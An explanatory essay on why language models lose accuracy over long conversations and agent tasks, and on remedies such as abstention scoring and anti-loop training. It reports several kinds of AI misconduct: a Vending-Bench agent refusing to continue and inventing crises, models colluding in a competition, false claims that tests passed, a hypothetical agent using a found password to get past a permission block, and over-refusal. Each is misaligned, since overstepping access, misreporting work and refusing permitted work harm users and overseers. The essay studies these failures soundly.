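In the last row, the final message contained everything the model would have needed in a new conversation. Even so, GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower than when it received all the pieces at the start, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The earlier conversation probably caused most of that difference, since the information was nearly the same.

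Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own replies were responsible. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions.

This small average combines large gains and losses. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores for software commands rose by 22 points, while scores for code fell by 13. Code scores may have fallen because an early draft of a program often contains useful work, which is lost along with the mistakes.

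The improvement seems to come from removing what the replies contained, not from shortening the context. In 264 of the conversations, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones.

Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instructions had hurt the model. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of these conversations. On average, though, 58% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference and 11% made the result worse. Some improvements were probably luck, because when the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

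### How small errors add up

Long tasks are difficult even when the instructions are complete from the start. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is

success = pⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Small differences in accuracy matter a lot:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
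|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a seemingly tiny gain on a short test can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects an error. They designed a very simple task to see what happens in practice.

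The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each message names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt.

With thinking turned off, all but the smallest Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 messages. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 messages. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did these tasks separately, but they had trouble doing both while keeping a running total.

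### Length alone

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills with errors. Sinha and colleagues separated these possible causes by replacing the model's earlier replies with ones they wrote, which let them set the share of wrong totals without changing the number or format of the replies. At the 100th message, they checked whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

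Even when all the earlier totals were correct, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at the 100th message than at the first. The models' own earlier errors couldn't have caused this drop, so it is good evidence that length alone can reduce accuracy. The drop was smaller in larger models. Three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at the 100th message, although a hundred short messages fill only a small part of a modern context window.

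Longer input can hurt a model's performance even when the added length has no content. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which performance fell when the extra text was blank space or tokens hidden from the model.

### The model's own errors

As Sinha and colleagues raised the share of wrong totals in the history, accuracy at the 100th message fell further. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. This resembles self-reinforcement in a repetition loop, except that the model keeps making errors instead of repeating the same words.

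Making models larger doesn't solve this problem. The three largest models, which were almost perfectly accurate when the history was correct, also became less accurate as the share of errors in it rose.

Thinking before each answer solved the problem in this task. With thinking on, the Qwen 3 models were about as accurate when all the earlier totals were wrong as when they were all correct. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers instead of likely text. The other is that the model doesn't see its earlier chains of thought, and its new ones didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

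Removing old messages from the context also reduced self-conditioning in a model without thinking, which supports the idea that the visible errors caused it. Removing messages works only when the model doesn't need them. Asking models to check their previous totals was less successful, because the checks filled up the context window and sometimes contained new mistakes.

Thinking didn't stop o3 and DeepSeek-R1 from doing worse when Laban and Hayashi gave them instructions in pieces. The tasks may explain the difference. In the running-total task, each message states exactly what to do next, so a model can ignore how often it has been wrong. With split instructions, it has to notice that an earlier assumption no longer holds, and more thinking may just build on that assumption.

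Self-conditioning makes the formula pⁿ too optimistic for most real tasks. It starts only after the first error, so it doesn't change the 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. But many tasks can succeed despite a few errors. If a 100-step task can succeed with up to two errors, and each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the task succeeds 92% of the time. If the first error raises the chance of another to 5% per step, the success rate falls to 56%. Length can also reduce accuracy, so even the 37% may be too high. However, a model that notices and repairs its errors can do better than the formula predicts.

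Signs of this also appear outside artificial tasks. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) gave five models 238 series of questions that patients had asked doctors on Reddit. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Depending on the model, a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong answer. These ratios alone don't show that one error caused the next, because some patients' cases are harder throughout.

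Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often hard to tell which step in a run was wrong.

### Which part of a long task fails first?

An overall score can hide which ability has failed. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers. Serval kept the model's answers in the context and ran the test 20 times with different records.

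The model counted correctly in all 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed rare, at around 0.4% per record. But it got worse at recognising duplicates. In runs with no error of this kind so far, the risk of a first one rose from 0.19% per record in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

In the second half, the model missed only 4 of 100 duplicates that had first appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, but 20 of 80 that had first appeared 150 records earlier. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times, compared with once in the first half. The model mainly had trouble with distant records and with telling new codes from a growing number of old ones, though the experiment can't separate these effects from length.

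Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The count now went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding hardly changed. Length can't be the main reason, because by the 100th record the inserted text had increased the context only from about 5,900 to 6,700 tokens, and the runs without it grew much longer than that with no counting errors.

Irrelevance doesn't seem to be the main reason either. The model also lost count in all 20 runs when the extra text was a useful list of the codes seen so far. In a later test of 200 records, it lost count in 19 of 20 runs when given a list of irrelevant codes in the same format. The extra text came between the model's last count and the next record, so it may have disrupted the pattern the model was continuing, whatever its content. These results clearly show that extra text can cause errors, but they are only weak evidence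 that irrelevant text does more harm than useful text.

To see what the count depended on, Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. The task partly required this, but the result also shows that the model had no independent count to correct itself with. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

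The same kind of reminder also prevented all counting errors when the irrelevant text was present, while neutral text of the same length did not. A single reminder after the first error led to a lasting recovery in only 4 of 15 runs. These results come from one small model doing a very simple count.

### An agent that runs a vending machine

Agents face all these problems together, and they also act on their mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. A model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered goods by email and instructed a second agent to stock the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The model saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens but could save notes.

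Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its shortest run.

The trouble began when the model assumed an order had arrived before it had, typically on the morning of the expected delivery date, when the goods could still arrive later that day. The second agent couldn't stock the machine and reported an error. The model could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery email.

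The model also acted on the false assumption that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist and wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. Then it announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model called it theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

When an automatic message told the model to continue, it refused because "the business is dead". It then replied with entries from an imaginary crime database, and later with a notice that the business was "METAPHYSICALLY IMPOSSIBLE", although by its own count it still had $476.

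Each false belief made the next event look like further proof. Because the model believed the goods had arrived, it concluded that the error was a system failure, and because it believed the business had closed, it concluded that the fee was theft. This is similar to building on a premature answer in a conversation, but here the model could have checked its assumption at any time by looking at the inventory again.

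Other models failed differently after making the same mistake about deliveries. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using the required format, so nothing happened. It did this for about 1,300 messages, often in nearly the same words, which looks like self-conditioning or a repetition loop. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

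Backlund and Petersson checked whether these breakdowns happened when the model's 30,000-token memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the memory filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length can't be the only explanation.

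The correlation is weak support for that conclusion, because leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to about 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, since a model that does less each day takes more days both to fill its memory and to reach the end of its run. The records of individual runs are better evidence. Several breakdowns began with a misunderstanding about a delivery, which can happen with any amount of text in the model's memory.

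Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run now lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

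That amount isn't comparable with scores from runs where a model has no rivals. It does suggest that current models can keep a business going much longer than those of early 2025, when even the longest-lasting model stopped making sales after 102 days on average. But an average balance can hide a run that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher average balance than the human player even though it sold nothing in one run.

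## What would a good response to confusion be?

The vending-machine agent that tried to report a daily fee to the FBI could have recovered by waiting for a delivery email. Waiting would have been a better way to handle its uncertainty, and it required no additional information.

Some missing knowledge is unavoidable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if 20% of the birthdays in a base model's training data appear only once, the model should be expected to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Developers therefore have to decide what a model should do when it lacks knowledge, as well as try to make such cases rarer.

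### Six requirements

A model should detect problems early, because a repetition loop becomes harder to escape with each cycle and an error in the context makes further errors more likely. An agent that detects at step 10 that it has misread its instructions also has much less to redo than one that detects this at step 500.

The model should then say plainly what is wrong. "I know six of these titles and can't name any more" is more useful than "this list may contain errors", because the reader then knows which part to trust. A precise probability isn't always plainer, as Kalai and colleagues show with the deliberately awkward example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". The model also has to state the problem in the answer itself, since reasoning models often express doubts in their chain of thought and then leave them out of the answer.

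The model should then return to the last sound point in its text, which may be well before the trouble became visible. OpenThinker3 kept restarting its eight-digit problem without dropping the early assumption that had caused the contradiction. If the model can't find a sound point, it should stop.

A model that stops partway through a task should still provide the good work it has done. A programmer who asked for five bug fixes can use three, provided the model identifies which three it finished. A model with partial knowledge can also give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". A model may have good reason to believe the second answer even if it doesn't know the date.

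A model that loses the thread should not make anything up to fill the gap. That includes false reports about its own work, such as a claim that tests passed when it never ran them, and made-up explanations of its own malfunction. Adding a warning to made-up content isn't enough, because the user could still act on that content.

Finally, confusion shouldn't loosen the usual limits on harmful conduct. Suppose an agent can't open a file because it lacks permission, then finds a colleague's password in another document. The password might let it finish the task, but being stuck doesn't give the agent permission to use it.

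These requirements can conflict with persistence. MiniMax-M3 finished most of its incomplete answers when given more tokens, and stopping at the first sign of difficulty would have lost them. A reasonable compromise is to continue while the work is producing something new, and otherwise to stop or change method.

### One request with four endings

One of the questions that Ivgi and colleagues used asks for 25 manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami. Their example answer has six titles, including *Sanctuary* and *Crying Freeman*. Suppose a model knows exactly those six. Its reply could end in four ways:

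| Ending | What the user can use | How visible the failure is | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth title repeats 19 times | Six titles | Obvious | A little time, and tokens the user may pay for |
| The model invents 19 more titles | Six titles, mixed with false ones | Hidden | Checking all 25, or relying on a false title |
| The model refuses to answer | Nothing | Obvious | Finding all the titles elsewhere |
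| The model lists six and says it knows no more | Six titles | Stated in the reply | Finding any further titles elsewhere |

The loop looks worst but does little damage, because the user can delete the repeats. Invented titles are harder to detect, and a user who picks at random from the second list has a 76% chance of picking one. The refusal misleads nobody, but the user doesn't get the six correct answers.

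A simple automatic check could reverse this ranking. A program that only tests whether a reply contains 25 different titles would accept the reply with invented titles and reject the other three. Someone who relied on that check might conclude that the most misleading model was the best one.

The wording of the short reply matters too. Ivgi and colleagues note that their source for the six titles leaves out *Spider-Man: The Manga*, which Wikipedia also credits to Ikegami. The reply "there are only six" would therefore be wrong, but "these are the six I know" would be true. For the Olympic rings, the model can go further and say that there are only five colours.

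### A scoring rule for abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training partly because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The paper examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up details. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a software repair passes a set of tests. An agent that honestly explains why it couldn't finish a repair gets a zero, the same score as an agent that submits a broken one.

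The proposed alternative sets a confidence threshold, *t*, and scores each reply as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only when the expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The confidence *p* must therefore exceed the threshold *t*.

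With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) The expected scores are then:

| Chance of being correct | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Better choice at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
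| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |

If each manga title in the earlier example counts as a separate answer, the short list scores 6, the refusal scores 0, and the list with 19 invented titles scores 6 − 57 = −51. Without the penalty, that list would also score 6.

The rule doesn't measure how easily a user can spot an error. If each repeated title counted as wrong, the loop would also score −51, although it would mislead almost nobody. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignore how serious an error is.

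The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Artificial Analysis's test of difficult factual questions appears to correspond to *t* = 0.5, where each wrong answer cancels one correct answer. Applying other penalties to its results for Claude Fable 5.1 (68% right and about 22% wrong) and Gemini 4 Carbon (about 59% right and 5% wrong) gives these approximate scores per 100 questions:

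| Threshold | Cost of an error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 14 |

Neither model was told about the stricter penalties, and either might have declined more questions if it had been. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the threshold. A model could then adjust its behaviour, and one model could in principle be best at every threshold. Some human exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, have similarly deducted points for wrong answers and told students so.

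Kalai and colleagues also want to add thresholds to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests for made-up answers. Otherwise, a model that guesses would still help its developer rank higher on most tests.

### Does this require calibrated confidence?

One objection is that a model can follow the rule only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a model is 90% confident on questions it gets right only half the time. At *t* = 0.75, it will answer all of them and lose an average of one point per question.

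There is good reason to take this objection seriously. When Mason and Anand asked models how confident they were, the models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than guessing would have. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar failure in DeepSeek-V3. They asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

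Their reply is that the model doesn't have to report a probability. It has to give the most useful response that meets the stated threshold, an ability they call behavioural calibration. A tester can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of correct and wrong answers. (One sentence in the paper reverses the condition and has the model abstain when its confidence is above the threshold.)

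For example, a tester could ask a model 100 questions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. If the model answers 80 questions both times and gets 60 right, the threshold isn't affecting its answers. If it answers 80 at 0.5 and 50 at 0.9, with 48 of those 50 correct, it is responding to the threshold sensibly. The tester also has to count the unanswered questions, because a model that always abstains never gives a wrong answer.

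This reply makes calibration easier to test but doesn't make the model calibrated. The model still needs an internal signal that distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The signal Nguyen and colleagues found is good enough to make the rule useful, but a demanding threshold would still expose many errors.

### Chat replies, chains of thought and agents

In a chat, stopping usually does little harm, because the user can read the partial answer, supply a missing detail or look elsewhere. The model can't erase words it has already written, so it should correct an error once, clearly, and then avoid repeating the step that caused it. For example, a model that keeps producing other animals when asked for the seahorse emoji should withdraw its claim that the emoji exists instead of apologising for each attempt.

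A chain of thought needs more freedom, because guesses and false starts can help a model solve a problem, and a wrong hypothesis does no harm if the model later rejects it. Sometimes the right response to uncertainty is to do more work rather than to answer "I don't know." When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

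A model still has to stop reasoning early enough to answer. If it runs out of tokens while thinking, the user gets nothing, even if the model has solved most of the problem. It should reserve enough tokens to report what it has established and what remains uncertain.

Agents are different because stopping can do harm. For example, an agent might be moving a company's customer records to a new database and deleting the old copies as it goes. If it gets confused halfway through and stops, neither database is complete, and the company may be unable to serve its customers. But continuing could destroy more records.

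The scoring rule treats abstention as free, but it is easy to add a cost. If an error costs *k* points and stopping costs *s*, continuing is better than stopping when

p − (1 − p)k > −s, which is the same as p > (k − s)/(1 + k).

Suppose an agent deleting records from a database gains 1 point if it does the job correctly and loses 9 if it makes a mistake. Before the first deletion, it can stop without losing any points, so it should begin only if it is more than 90% confident. Halfway through, it might lose 5 points by stopping, and the threshold falls to (9 − 5)/10, or 40%. Doubt that should have kept the agent from starting may therefore be too weak a reason to stop midway.

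The best time for an agent to check its work is just before an irreversible action. An agent migrating a database, for example, could copy all the records, verify the copy and ask for approval before deleting anything. If a problem appears later, it may still be able to restore a backup, or pause new deletions while keeping both databases available.

The agent also has to hand over the problem properly. *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI*, a training page for developers, recommends deciding in advance when a system should ask for human input and how it can transfer control in a "meaningful and intelligible" way. For the database, a useful message would list the records the agent had moved, those it had deleted and anything it was unsure about. The vending-machine agent appealed to a nonexistent executive team and gave no comparable account of the problem.

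### What developers' own documents ask for

OpenAI's guidance has moved from specific habits towards general values. The first version of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included the defaults "Express uncertainty" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It also told models to be thorough while respecting length limits. The 2025 *Model Spec* states the broader goal of making models useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers.

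OpenAI revised its Model Spec again in October 2026. According to the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and honesty and transparency among the others. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Confusion is often one of those situations. A user who asks for 25 titles rarely says what the model should do if it knows only six, but most users would presumably prefer six real titles to 25 unreliable ones.

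Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be very helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and concerned for the world. Its standards include calibrated uncertainty and admitting ignorance when it matters. The short list fits these aims better than the inventions or the bare refusal because it is both helpful and honest. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, and answer thrashing is one example of such a mismatch.

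Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In the password example, the agent would have to leave the file unopened. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Without the ban on hidden reasoning, a model could obey the rule about failing but conceal why it had failed.

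Microsoft's draft code of conduct is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It therefore can't explain how Microsoft's current models behave. An older Microsoft principle, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Microsoft · Responsible AI*, is that systems should "fail gracefully". That is a sensible aim, but a developer still has to decide whether an empty reply, a partial result or a request for help would be graceful in a particular case.

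### The cost of too much abstention

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no factual errors, but it is useless. It scores 0 at every threshold. At *t* = 0.9, Claude Fable 5.1 would score lower, at roughly −130, even though it answered 68% of the questions correctly. Such a severe penalty may suit questions about drug doses, but it would be a poor way to choose a model for suggesting book titles.

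Unnecessary abstention lowers a model's score even under a fairly strict rule. If a model declines 50 questions that it would have answered with 90% accuracy, it loses 30 points at *t* = 0.75, because each answer would have earned 0.6 on average. The more cautious models in PhantomBench tended to withhold useful answers in this way on common real concepts.

Post-training can also make a model refuse requests unnecessarily. Apertus 1.5, for example, became much more likely to refuse prompts that sounded dangerous but were mostly harmless. This differs from admitting ignorance, but in both cases the user loses a useful answer. Excessive abstention isn't inevitable, though. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested almost never refused programming requests that had solutions.

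A model can hedge too much even when it doesn't refuse to answer. The forum post *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes a section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview on "excessive uncertainty" about the model's own experiences. That subject is unusually difficult, so the example doesn't show that the model hedges too much about ordinary facts. But the same habit would be unhelpful there, because if a model attaches "I may be wrong" to every answer, the warning doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

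Asking the user questions also has drawbacks, but some questions are necessary, as when someone asks for a dog's dose of medicine without giving its weight. Kalai and colleagues mention a less obvious case, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The model may misunderstand the question even when it is quite confident in its answer.

The scoring rule can help separate useful questions from needless ones. Suppose *t* is 0.75 and the penalty for interrupting the user is 0.2 points. If a question would raise the model's chance of being correct from 80% to 95%, the expected score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, or to 0.6 after the penalty. If the question would raise the chance only from 95% to 97%, the expected score falls from 0.8 to 0.68 after the penalty, so the model should answer without asking. For an agent working overnight, the penalty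 may be much larger, because one unnecessary question can halt the work until morning.

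## How can models be made to recover?

Anyone running a model can change how its software selects tokens. This takes minutes and doesn't change the weights. A developer can also train the model further, which takes more resources but can change what the model does when it has no good next step.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes a model more likely to leave a loop. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens and rescales the others. Suppose a model has begun to repeat itself and gives the next token of the loop a probability of 0.90. Two useful alternatives get 0.04 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.04 is spread over thousands of odd tokens. With a threshold of 0.95, the software keeps only the first three tokens, and the loop token's probability rises to about 0.94. Nucleus sampling therefore helps prevent nonsense, but it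 makes the model slightly less likely to leave the loop than it would be with unmodified sampling.

Ivgi and colleagues found that when models listed facts, raising the temperature or using nucleus sampling led to less repetition but more made-up facts. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" because changing it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn.

### Repetition penalties

Penalties act on the logits of tokens that the model has already used. The common versions differ in what they count:

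| Setting | Effect on the next token |
|---|---|
| Repetition or presence penalty | Makes every token already used less likely, however often it has appeared |
| Frequency penalty | Lowers a token's logit by a fixed amount for each time it has appeared |
| No-repeat rule | Forbids any token that would complete an earlier sequence of a chosen length |

All of them can interfere with legitimate repetition. A program has to use the same name for a variable every time, and a penalty makes each reuse less likely. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, warns that strong penalties can also damage quotations, names such as "New York" and structured data with recurring field names. A no-repeat rule can stop exact copying but still let the model repeat an idea in different words.

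In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested penalties on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled Qwen with 14 billion parameters. The frequency penalty failed badly, even at low strengths. With a penalty of 0.3 per use, a comma that has appeared 100 times loses 30 from its logit, which divides its odds by about ten trillion. A long chain of thought soon reaches such counts, and the model can no longer use ordinary punctuation and common words. QwQ-32B repeated one token until its penalty became too high, then switched to another and repeated that.

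A fixed penalty avoids this runaway effect but is often too weak. If the next token in a loop has odds of 999 to 1, subtracting 1 from its logit lowers them only to about 370 to 1, and each further cycle can push them up again. If the word that would lead out of the loop has also appeared before, the software subtracts the same amount from both logits, and the odds between them don't change. Ginart and colleagues still found loops in up to about 4% of responses at low temperatures when they used the repetition penalty.

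Their own method borrows from file compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy. At each step, the software calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to a compressed version of the recent text. A token that continues a copied passage adds almost nothing, while a token that doesn't appear in the previous 512 adds about 17 bits. The software multiplies these numbers by 0.15 and adds them to the logits, which favours new material. A common word is at a disadvantage if it appeared recently, but the disadvantage doesn't grow with every use.

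This method almost eliminated loops in both models without lowering their scores on two reasoning tests, and it slowed generation by at most 0.55%. However, the largest difference between two tokens is about 18 bits, or 2.7 in the logits, which divides the odds by only 15. Under greedy decoding, that couldn't end a loop with odds of 999 to 1, so the method presumably acts while the loop is still weak. It may also interfere when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times.

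Repetition penalties could also encourage models to make things up. After a model has listed the five colours of the Olympic rings, a penalty makes those five names less likely but doesn't penalise "purple", which would be wrong. Ivgi and colleagues left penalties for later work, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

### Early training methods against repetition

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues published in 2020, explicitly lowers the probability of repeated or otherwise unwanted tokens. Ordinary training adds −log *p* to the loss for the correct next token, which rewards a high probability. Unlikelihood training also adds

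−log(1 − p)

for each unwanted token, where *p* is that token's probability. The extra loss is only about 0.1 when *p* is 0.1 but 2.3 when *p* is 0.9, so training pushes hardest against the repetitions the model is most likely to produce.

Xu, Liu and colleagues, who measured self-reinforcement in 2022, also trained a model to reverse it. They used artificial texts that repeated a sentence many times, and taught the model to give each new copy a fixed fraction of the previous copy's probability. If the fraction is a half, a probability of 0.4 falls to 0.2 for the next copy and 0.1 for the one after. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), the training greatly reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

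Newer methods use the model's own loops as training examples. Liquid AI did this with a small reasoning model that runs on phones (*LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, January 2026). For each prompt, the model wrote six responses, and a second model scored them and chose the best. If any of the six looped, the developers used it as the bad example, even if another response had scored lower. During the reinforcement learning that followed, they also penalised repeated sequences of tokens.

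After the model learned from example reasoning, 14.98% of its responses looped. That share fell to 4.32% after preference training and 0.36% after reinforcement learning. Both later stages also trained other abilities, so these numbers don't show how much of the fall came from the measures against loops.

### Antidoom: changing the first token of a loop

Comparing whole responses is an imprecise way to remove a loop, because most tokens in a looping response are harmless. In July 2026, Liquid AI published a more precise method, Antidoom, in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*.

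The developers first run the model at a low temperature on difficult prompts that tend to cause loops. A program looks for a section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, then finds the first token of the first repeat. Suppose the model writes "Wait, let me check the sum again. The digits add up to 18" and then keeps repeating those two sentences. The program selects the second "Wait", where the model could still have continued differently.

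The program then collects the tokens that the model ranked highest at that position. It removes very short ones and those that aren't letters or numbers, and keeps up to 20 plausible alternatives. Each training example consists of the text before the loop, the rejected token and the alternatives. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, " the" started 11.4% of the loops, " So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%.

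These words are also useful in ordinary reasoning, so the developers limit how often any one of them appears as the rejected token. Training makes the alternatives more likely than the rejected token at that single position. It spreads the probability over several alternatives because a single replacement could become the next overused word. The method lets the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives move fairly freely but keeps the other logits close to their original values.

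Looping fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another company, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. For LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one or two hours on one GPU.

Liquid AI stops training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of the examples. By then, loop rates have typically fallen from 20–30% to 1–2%, with little harm to the model. Training longer tended to make the model worse, often by creating new loops.

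New loops can also appear after a successful first round, because the model now takes different paths and other tokens start to trigger loops. This is what one would expect if the model still lacks a useful next step in some places. The developers then collect the new loops and train again, which reduces the rate further. Antidoom doesn't check whether an alternative leads to the right answer. In the earlier example, the circular step had a probability of 0.30 and each of the five hard steps had 0.14. Removing the circular step and sharing its probability equally would give each hard step 0.20, so the model would move on but choose the correct step only one time in five.

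Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean the models could already solve many of the problems they had been looping on. However, the company is reporting on its own method, and the results cover only two small models. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

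The method also changed which temperature worked best. Before training, both models scored higher as the temperature rose, because they looped less. After training, they did best at low temperatures and lost accuracy as the temperature approached 1. Higher temperatures seem to have helped these two models mainly by reducing loops, although developers often recommend them on the grounds that randomness helps reasoning models explore.

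### Learning from its own single-message answers

Antidoom can only locate a mistake when the model repeats itself, and a model that answers too early in a conversation may never do so. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models to avoid the drop in performance that Laban and Hayashi measured when instructions arrive in pieces. They relied on each model's existing ability to solve many of the same problems when it received all the pieces at once.

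In the first of two training stages, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing detail, and to answer only once it has everything. The final answers in these examples are correct answers the model itself gave when the same problem was posed in a single message.

In the second stage, two copies of the model work on the same problem. The student goes through the conversation and writes its own replies. The teacher, a fixed copy, sees all the pieces in one message. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities in the final answer closer to the teacher's. Because both copies have the same information, the student learns only to handle a different presentation of it.

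Chen and colleagues trained and tested the models on school maths problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | All at once, before | All at once, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 39.2 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 52.6 |
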